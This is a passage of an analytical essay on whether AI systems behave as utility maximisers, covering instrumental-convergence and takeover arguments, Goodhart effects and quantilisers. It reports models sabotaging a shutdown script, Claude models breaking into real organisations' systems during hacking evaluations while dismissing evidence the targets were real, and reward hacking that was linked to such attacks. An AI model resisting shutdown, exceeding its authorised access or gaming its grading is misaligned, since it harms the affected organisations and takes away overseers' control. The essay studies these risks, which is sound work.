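The figure of 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and no model on any task did reliably better for an outcome it ranked high. Urging the models improved their writing, and the judges detected the improvement, so neither a lack of ability nor insensitive judging explains the result. The models also did worse when the money went to a harmful cause, so they took some notice of what it was for.

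The fitted utilities could still be accurate if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real, because a maximiser that thinks its essay will change nothing has no reason to try harder for the lives it values most. The models' poor work for harmful causes doesn't show that they believed it, because they may have learned to do this without considering whether the causes are real. Zhou and Ackerman have shown that the rankings don't predict effort, but not that the models have no goals.

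In a study by Slama and colleagues, models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Together with the choices that Wang and colleagues observed, this suggests that a fitted ranking is a better guide to what a model will select or decline than to how hard it will work.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

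Hägele and colleagues approached the subject through mistakes. If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way every time. If it were what they call a hot mess, its mistakes should differ from one attempt to the next. They separated these possibilities with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers spread around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. One that says 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. One that alternates between 11 and 13 has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Its error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 5, so variance makes up a fifth of it. Hägele and colleagues call that fraction error-incoherence. For multiple-choice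 questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, this share fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

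In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate each step an optimiser took towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several attempts at the same question reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, though a system acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

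RobertM objected that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would almost never be wrong, yet its error-incoherence would be close to 1. That score would give no reassurance about what the model was trying to do. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. He also thought the headline claim about model size was misleading, since larger models were no less coherent in most experiments. And small models that fail to imitate an optimiser lack the ability to do so, so their failure is not evidence of what they are inclined to do.

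Graham and colleagues found a further problem in the multiple-choice results. When a model answers with a single letter, the score for a set of questions is roughly

answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ answers that are wrong.

A model that gets every question right eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The score can therefore rise simply because a model improves. Take two invented models that each answer ten questions ten times:

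| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Success rate on each of the others | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 19 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 12 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 12/52 = 0.23 | 9/19 = 0.47 |

The larger model makes fewer mistakes and changes its answer less often, but its score is twice as high. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. I think this refutes the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions, at least for the models in that comparison.

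The result about long reasoning is more reliable. The flaw tends to lower the score when a model gets more questions wrong, so it is unlikely to explain why the score rose on questions that needed more thought. But models reason longer about harder questions, so the difficulty itself might scatter the answers. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. Another critic answered that some questions may simply have more answers that a long argument can make plausible, whoever is arguing. The link between long reasoning and scattered errors seems real, but the experiments don't establish that the reasoning causes the scatter.

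In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author named two other kinds of coherence that the paper didn't study: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The second kind matters a lot here because a model might single-mindedly pursue a different bad goal in each attempt. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

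### Contradictions in newer models

A perfect maximiser can still give varying answers to a question if it is indifferent between them or if the question has more than one reasonable reading. Graham and colleagues give an example of the second case. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished their work, which looked like a wish to survive. When other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the work, most of the resistance disappeared.

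To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it's all right to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. The 16 standard models included GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the most recent models in any of these studies. On average, the standard models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

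Models retrained on a narrow set of bad examples did far worse. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, but a model whose identity changes between answers is weak evidence of how a system with a stable bad goal would behave. The insecure-code model had also become worse at mathematics, so some of its contradictions may be due to incompetence. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data removed the problem in the one pair of models where Graham and colleagues tried it.

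Graham and colleagues chose questions that developers also care about, so the newest models' good results may reflect a lot of training on what to say. The questions also seldom involve giving up some of one good thing for more of another. A model could answer all 175 consistently and still have no utility function that determines how much honesty it would trade for how much kindness.

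## The argument that maximising machines are dangerous

Today's language models may have no settled utility function, but the best-known argument about AI danger concerns machines far more capable than they are. It has four premises:

- Maximisation: advanced AI systems will choose as if to maximise some utility function.
- Convergence: for most utility functions, the best plan includes gaining power and resisting interference.
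- Misalignment: developers can't reliably specify a utility function that avoids this, or reliably instil one in a machine.
- Capability: an advanced machine that tries to take power from people will be able to do it.

If all four premises are true, whoever builds such a machine will probably lose control of it, whatever they intended. The maximisation premise rests mostly on the coherence argument, which at best shows that capable machines will resemble maximisers in some situations. The other premises are easiest to judge if we first assume that the machine maximises.

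### Paperclips and chess

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine is a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its programmers meant well but made a big mistake in designing its goals. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

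A machine built to maximise paperclips could have reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. Suppose it estimates that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and that the chance of being switched off is 10%. The expected number of paperclips is then 900,000. If disabling the switch removes that risk but takes effort that would have produced 1,000 paperclips, the expected number rises to 999,000. The same calculation applies if the machine maximises the number of patients cured.

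*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he said would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is turned off. It would also break into other machines and copy itself, because more computers would help it play.

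Both writers thought that a maximiser would also try to keep its goals from being changed. If the owners of the paperclip machine plan to make it value staples instead, it will oppose the plan because fewer paperclips would result. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, such as a machine that adopts a taste for revenge and advertises it to deter attackers. Bostrom pointed out that a friendly machine would try to stay friendly for the same reason. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and doubted that people have one.

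In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these examples into two general claims. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on one island. The thesis implies that even a very intelligent machine need not be kind, but it doesn't establish which goals real machines are likely to have.

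The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some means, such as survival or resources, would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because a machine might seek these things the way people file tax returns, without any urge to. He also thought that survival might matter less to software than to us. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, provided the other copies still have the same goal.

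### How many goals favour power

The phrase "a wide range of goals" is too vague to test. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes it precise by treating an agent's utility function as a random draw, which represents complete ignorance of what the agent wants. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything.

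Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. One action lets the agent choose later between A and B, and another leads straight to C. Since the draw treats outcomes alike, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Two times in three, the agent will take the action that leaves A and B open. If there were ten outcomes and one action left nine of them open, the agent would take that action nine times in ten.

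Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger range also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to get there. Extra money or computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, because it helps with nearly any goal.

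Survival fits the definition too. Once a machine is destroyed, the world follows a single lottery that the machine can't affect. If it had survived, it could have brought about roughly that lottery by doing nothing, and many others by acting. Free information also never reduces an agent's range, since the agent can always ignore it.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that showing power is useful is easy but uninteresting if "power" just means being able to get what you want without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results are informative because they show that agents will make sacrifices to gain power, as well as accept it when it requires none. But he grants that his conditions are hard to meet. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A politician who seizes the presidency can command an army but can no longer have a quiet private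 life, so neither position includes everything the other offers.

We might hope for a better measure of power that could rank any two positions. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. With three outcomes, his proof compares two positions:

- In the veto position, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2.
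- In the boost position, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

Give the agent's best outcome a utility of 1, its worst 0 and the middle one m. The veto position, which lets it rule out the worst outcome, has an expected utility of (1 + m)/2. The boost position, which lets it make the best outcome more likely, has an expected utility of (3 + m)/5. An agent that is easily pleased, with m above 1/3, therefore prefers the veto position, while one with m below 1/3 prefers the boost position. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we don't know m, so we can't say which position it is more likely to choose.

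In 2021, Alex Turner and four co-authors published an earlier theorem about agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and aims to maximise its total reward over time. The theorem compares two choices, where the possible long-run futures after the first include a matching copy of all those after the second. If the agent gives enough weight to the distant future, the first choice is at least as good as the second in at least half of the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states.

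One of their examples was the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on the same screen forever, whereas a surviving player can still reach many different screens. If we assign rewards to screens at random, the best policy usually avoids the ghost, even though the rewards may have nothing to do with points.

According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad examined several theorems of this kind in 2024 and argued that they don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. One gap is that an agent can keep its own options open without taking away anyone else's, as a Pac-Man player does by avoiding the ghost. Tarsney raises the same issue with a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that any one of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents have a reason to fight over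 power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

Gallow examined Bostrom's list of useful means in a 2024 paper. He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires tend to keep their desires, leave less to chance and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He found no such tendency for them to survive, improve themselves or gather resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. His result conflicts less with Tarsney's than it seems to, because Tarsney's proofs apply only where survival or money gives an agent more choices, and whether they do depends on the situation.

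The larger weakness is that Tarsney offers no argument that the first superintelligent agent's goals will resemble a random draw. He is right that a 50% chance of that agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But learning from human writing and human approval might make a model much less likely than a random agent to seek power, or more likely if the rewards favour getting things done by any means.

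### Choosing hard by a flawed measure

The misalignment premise could hold because developers write down the wrong objective, or because the system they train doesn't adopt the objective they wrote. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that both failures are unavoidable. Training works from limited examples, a model of limited size can't represent every pattern, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best settings. If nearly all the photographs of insects in the training set were taken among leaves, a model may learn to look for leaves. It will then do well in training but fail on an insect on a kitchen table. Turner's cleaning robot, which might have learned to like crumbs instead of clean floors, has the same problem.

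A slightly wrong objective can also do more damage as a machine gets better at pursuing it. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a good measure of something tends to stop being one once people aim at the measure itself.

Suppose a hospital scores staffing plans with a formula and adopts the plan with the highest score. For 999 plans in every 1,000, the score equals the plan's true worth, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The remaining plan exploits a flaw in the formula, perhaps by discharging patients who are still ill. It scores 100, but its true worth is −50. The results depend on how many plans the hospital's computer compares:

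| Plans compared | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Average score of the winner | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 66.9 | −27.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 100.0 | −50.0 |

The formula is right about 99.9% of plans in every row. Comparing ten plans works much better than taking the first one, so a hospital that tested the formula on that scale would be pleased with it. Comparing ten thousand almost guarantees a disaster, because the search is thorough enough to find the rare plans that the formula gets most wrong. The score keeps rising down the table, so the hospital couldn't detect the problem from the score. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't find out in advance when more optimisation will start to make outcomes worse, so they should limit how hard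 they optimise general-purpose systems.

Other errors are much less harmful. Suppose that a plan's true worth and the error in its score are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of ten plans will score about 2.2 and be worth about 1.1, while the best-scoring of a thousand will score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3. Half of the score is error in both cases, but the hospital still gets a better plan by searching harder. The argument therefore depends on errors that are occasionally huge. Maier and colleagues consider this the plausible default, since the mathematical conditions that rule it out are narrow. That seems reasonable for a machine that can take many unusual actions, but nobody has measured whether such errors occur in the objectives that AI companies use.

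Experts disagree about how hard it is to instil good goals. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that nobody knows how to give a modern AI any goal or disposition robustly. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether this will be a hard problem. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model to a chosen level of caution about investments, but their result doesn't show that such a preference would survive in situations unlike the model's training.

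### Utility that levels off

The paperclip machine is so dangerous partly because its utility function has no upper limit. People seldom want anything without limit. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of oxygen. A diver with a broken air supply will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land keeps stockpiling oxygen canisters forever.

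But an upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee a limit on effort. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. Suppose its utility is 1 if the car is red and stays red, and 0 otherwise. After one coat of paint, it puts the probability of success at 99.9%. If another inspection and a fence would raise that to 99.99%, they would raise its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. The next improvement, to 99.999%, would add only a tenth as much, but it would still add something. If the machine has no other use for its resources, it will keep using them as long as doing so reduces the risk of failure at all.

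A bounded maximiser would stop if its utility function also counted the resources it used. If the resources for each improvement lowered its utility by 0.0001, it would make the first improvement, which adds 0.0009, and skip the next, which adds 0.00009. So whether it stops depends on what else its utility function contains. Tarsney's results don't depend on unlimited utility either, because when there are finitely many outcomes, utility has a maximum.

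A limit does make a machine much less willing to gamble. Suppose the car-painting machine could take over the world, which would raise its chance of getting the car painted the right colour from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the takeover fails, people will scrap the machine and paint the car blue. The machine gains by trying only if the chance of failure is below about 0.09%. By contrast, a machine that values every paperclip equally, and could make a million safely or a trillion after a takeover, would try if the takeover's chance of success were only slightly above one in a million.

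An upper limit therefore protects people while a takeover would be risky, but not once it becomes nearly certain to succeed. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* reaches a similar view. It suggests that, for now, developers may do well to give AIs the things they want that take few resources to provide, but warns that AIs with such preferences would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

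Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a machine with many goals will be hard to satisfy, because one goal without a limit is enough to use up whatever resources the others leave. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources. Its main goal needs one unit and gives a utility of 1 when met. It also gets 0.001 utility for every unit it spends on titanium cubes. It will spend one unit on its main goal and the other 99 on cubes, even though the cubes add only 0.099 to its utility.

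By the same arithmetic, the machine could spare people. Suppose people need one unit to live well, and the machine gets 0.01 from leaving it to them. It will leave them that unit, because the cubes it could make instead are worth only 0.001. Even a very weak concern for people would be enough if it outweighed the value of a few more cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such a machine would lose little by leaving us alone, but say that it would need some reason to do so. They compare us to chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. They also doubt that a machine that wanted to keep people around would treat them in a way they'd welcome.

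### Whether the machine would succeed

Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful, quite possibly unrivalled, and able to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal. It would do research far faster than people, cost almost nothing to copy, and might persuade its keepers to let it out of a sealed computer. Omohundro thought that a machine would treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve.

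The convergence premise is stronger for machines that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can have its favourite outcome, so no maximiser prefers any other position. We also no longer need to compare a veto with a boost, because absolute power includes both. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. A machine with a good chance of getting it should therefore be inclined to seek it whatever its goals, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a lot in the attempt.

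If the future instead contains many powerful agents that can check one another, as governments and companies do now, agents will have to give up a lot to pursue power and will rarely gain it completely. In that case, Tarsney says, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what machines will do. His theorems don't show which future is more likely. That depends on how quickly one system could overtake all the others and the people watching it.

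### Whether danger requires a maximiser

Many critics reject the argument because real AI systems aren't maximisers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the argument relies on a hidden assumption that a model must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, and that his company's researchers had found models to be psychologically far more complicated. He still thought that models could be dangerous, for example if one decided that it was playing a video game in which the aim was to defeat everyone else.

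Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a crafty machine determined to destroy humanity could do so. Its doubt is more basic: whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that danger requires much less than a utility function. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It needn't have feelings or a single goal. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* uses a machine that makes titanium cubes as an illustration, but predicts that a real AI would have a "weird mix of motivations". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines don't care about us and use the world's resources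 for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

An agent does not have to be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. People have conquered countries without satisfying the independence axiom, one of the conditions for maximising expected utility. A burglar with cyclic preferences about lunch can still plan a burglary, and a company whose board has cyclic majority preferences can still buy up a town's water supply.

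Turner and Prasad Tadepalli gave the reply some formal support in 2022, when they extended the earlier theorem to many ways of making decisions, from optimal to random. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, this is possible even if an agent aims for its favourite outcome only 60% of the time, and for each of the others 20% of the time. Averaged over all the goals it might have, it still aims for C one time in three, so it takes the action that leaves A and B open two times in three. The same is true of an agent that always aims for its least favourite outcome. The result comes from counting outcomes, so it doesn't need maximisation. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about whether an agent would fight to keep its options, since even an agent that picks outcomes at random fits the result, and that agent wouldn't give up anything for the wider choice.

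Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger conclusions still rely on something close to maximisation. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that building superhuman AI would by default lead to a loss of control, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Part of the argument is that one unsatisfied preference would lead a machine to use all the remaining resources in the universe. That follows if the machine compares every possible use of every resource and acts on the slightest advantage, but not if it pursues each task very capably and has no settled view of what should happen to distant galaxies. Such a machine might wreck a power station to finish a task without going on to seek out another.

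*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that an AI able to cure cancer won't stay moderate, because a mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little and then stops. A lazy machine might also build a hard-working one to do its job. The paper presents this as a prediction drawn from past research on the problem, and none of the theorems above proves it. Much of the dispute about extinction is therefore about whether training that makes systems persistent also makes their goals unlimited.

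### Reckless pursuit of a task

Some recent evidence concerns persistence. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident. The models had been told to retrieve a piece of secret information from a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. The models worked on the task for about 10 to 34 hours at a time.

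Anthropic found two kinds of misbehaviour: recklessness, in which the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, in which they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from various points in the record and added stronger signs that it was on the real internet. It admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

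The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, though it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

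The models in these incidents resemble Omohundro's chess robot in that they gained access to other people's systems because it seemed useful for an unrelated goal, without first being given a desire for power. They also treated some barriers as problems to solve. We can see that this sort of behaviour is dangerous without finding a utility function that fits all of a model's choices.

The resemblance is only partial. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide what the models had done and no cooperation between them. In some cases a model tried to abandon the task. A machine seeking lasting power would have had reasons to keep its access and hide its actions. The tests also involved instructions to attack something, so they are poor evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary work, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet. These are also a company's findings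 about its own products, although METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate.

The causes of this behaviour bear on the misalignment premise. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that reward hacking contributes to attempts to break out of test environments. In a simulation of another company's incident, none of Anthropic's ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed grading did so in 38% of runs. A model that learns to exploit a flawed measure may therefore also learn to cross other boundaries.

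Anthropic also blames its decision to release a version of Claude Mythos 5 trained without a few exercises designed to teach it proper limits, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. It had also trained a version with the exercises, but it worried that they made models lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Tests before release had shown only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model worse behaved.

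## Machines designed not to maximise

Expected utility theory could be a bad basis for building machines even if it is a sound account of rational choice. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and a maximiser will give up any amount of what its utility function leaves out for a slightly higher score. In an early online discussion of this problem, one participant wanted machines built on a theory that "typically results in localized screw-ups", and pointed to control systems, which include thermostats.

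Others replied that if a machine skilfully pursues the wrong goal, the fault lies in the goal, not in decision theory. They also suspected that control systems seem safe only because they are too simple to do much. One added that even a simple controller can amplify a disturbance at certain frequencies until the system fails. The first reply is right about the theory, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to choose a design knowing that the goal is incomplete.

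Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the objection a mathematical form. They consider a very capable agent that scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. They prove that, under certain conditions, an objective that is safe to maximise must contain an enormous amount of information. It must in effect list many safe outcomes, so the total is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number on the list. The list must be long because the designer can't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. For an agent that runs the software of a power grid, one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the list might need millions of outcomes.

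The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement remains huge, but they treat the groups as independent of each other. Human preferences are more structured than that, so the real requirement is probably smaller.

Under the same conditions, incompetence is harmless: a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. Between incompetence and catastrophic maximisation there is a useful range, in which an agent optimises a flawed objective only a little and does better than it would by acting at random. The proof shows that this range exists, but not how a developer could find it.

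### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a machine with a target of an expected nine paperclips, which meets this target once it assigns a 90% probability to having made ten.

Simon's house seller satisficed by taking the first good enough offer, so the order in which offers arrived determined which one she took. A machine that compares thousands of plans at once has no such order. Buying a box of paperclips and seizing a steelworks both meet the target, and the definition of satisficing gives the machine no reason to prefer buying the box. Some extreme plans are also easy to carry out. The machine might build a second machine that gathers resources and makes paperclips without limit, and the second machine could continue long after the first had its nine paperclips.

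Changing the goal from "at least nine" paperclips to "exactly nine" helps only in part. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* starts from goals of this kind, in which the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. A target of nine rules out a plan that is certain to produce a million paperclips, but it allows a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of producing nine million and otherwise none, because the expected number is still nine.

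The designer could instead count at most nine paperclips in each outcome before averaging, which would make that gamble nearly worthless. The machine would then be an ordinary maximiser with an upper limit on its utility. Like the machine that painted the car, it would have a reason to keep checking its work.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit on maximising, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantiliser starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the base distribution.

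No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of choosing an action at random from that distribution. Suppose that one in a million of a person's likely actions would cause a disaster, and that q is 1%. The risk of disaster is then at most one in ten thousand, which it reaches if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%.

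The hospital with the flawed formula, where one staffing plan in 1,000 got a very high score but was disastrous, shows how the choice of q matters. If the base distribution is a random plan, a quantiliser gets these results:

| Fraction q | Chance that the plan exploits the flaw | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (any plan) | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.9 |
| 1% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −50.0 |

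The bound holds in every row, but at 1% the hospital already does worse than it would by picking a plan at random. To choose q well, the hospital would need to know how common the flawed plans are and how much harm they do.

The bound limits the chance of success as well as the chance of harm. If a researcher acting normally has a one-in-a-billion chance of curing a disease, a 1% quantiliser based on that researcher has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well.

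*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee holds. It divides an action's true worth into a part the designer wrote down and a hidden part she left out. If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, a quantiliser has the best guarantee available. It must draw its action at random, because an agent that always picks the same action may pick the one with the hidden flaw.

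The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be very good. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. A quantiliser with q at 50% might keep only the harmful half. In that case only plain imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have vast effects that nobody foresees.

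Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people playing and beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

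### Many decisions and an imperfect base

The bound applies to a single draw, and a machine that quantilises each decision separately can exceed it. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, and a person takes each one independently one time in a thousand. The person then causes the disaster one time in a million. A machine that quantilises at 1% on each step can take each one time in ten, which raises the risk to one in a hundred. If it drew a complete two-step plan from the top 1% instead, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand.

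Complete plans for a long task are hard to list and rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimisation.

The base distribution may also be less trustworthy than the people it imitates. Developers of language models already use a method related to quantilising. When they train a model for reward, they penalise it for departing from an earlier version that only predicts text. They measure the departure as the average evidence, in bits, that an observer would get from the new model's behaviour that it came from the new model and not the earlier one. By this measure, a 1% quantiliser departs from its base distribution by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

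*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent can stay close to a prediction of human behaviour and still act unlike people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor might give a one-in-a-thousand chance to something no person would ever do, because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. A 1% quantiliser based on that predictor could then do it one time in ten.

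Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor. Once something unprecedented happens, an agent can follow a plan with nearly the highest possible utility while departing from the predictor by little more than the number of bits needed to describe its utility function and the new event. The bound also includes a term that depends on how simply the predictor's record can be described. The result holds however safely the trusted people behaved. More data about them helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

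A strict enough limit would still work, but it would also prevent much useful behaviour. When the researchers trained a real language model for reward, it exploited its predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using a predictor that requests human help when it is unsure, but they don't yet have a practical way to build and test one.

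### Goals with target ranges

An animal has to keep its temperature and food supply within certain ranges, and too much heat or food can kill it. Biologists call this homeostasis. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that evolution has had five hundred million years to equip animals to balance feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, while AI designers usually put everything into one objective function.

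Roland Pihlakas has argued since 2017 for giving machines goals of the same kind, and *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* brings his earlier posts together. Each goal has a target, and the machine loses points for going too far above or below it. A machine that should keep 100 paperclips in stock then has no reason to make a million, because it would lose points for the excess.

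How the designer combines the goals matters too. Suppose a machine has ten hours to divide between two goals, and the first earns 1.1 points an hour and the second 1 point. If it maximises the total points, it will spend all ten hours on the first. If the value of each goal instead grows with the logarithm of the time spent on it, with the same weights, the best division is about 5.2 hours on the first and 4.8 on the second.

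A machine built this way may still be an expected utility maximiser whose utility function peaks in the middle. It could take extreme measures to make sure that its stock never leaves the target range. Having several targets restrains it only if those measures would make it miss another target. Pihlakas describes homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

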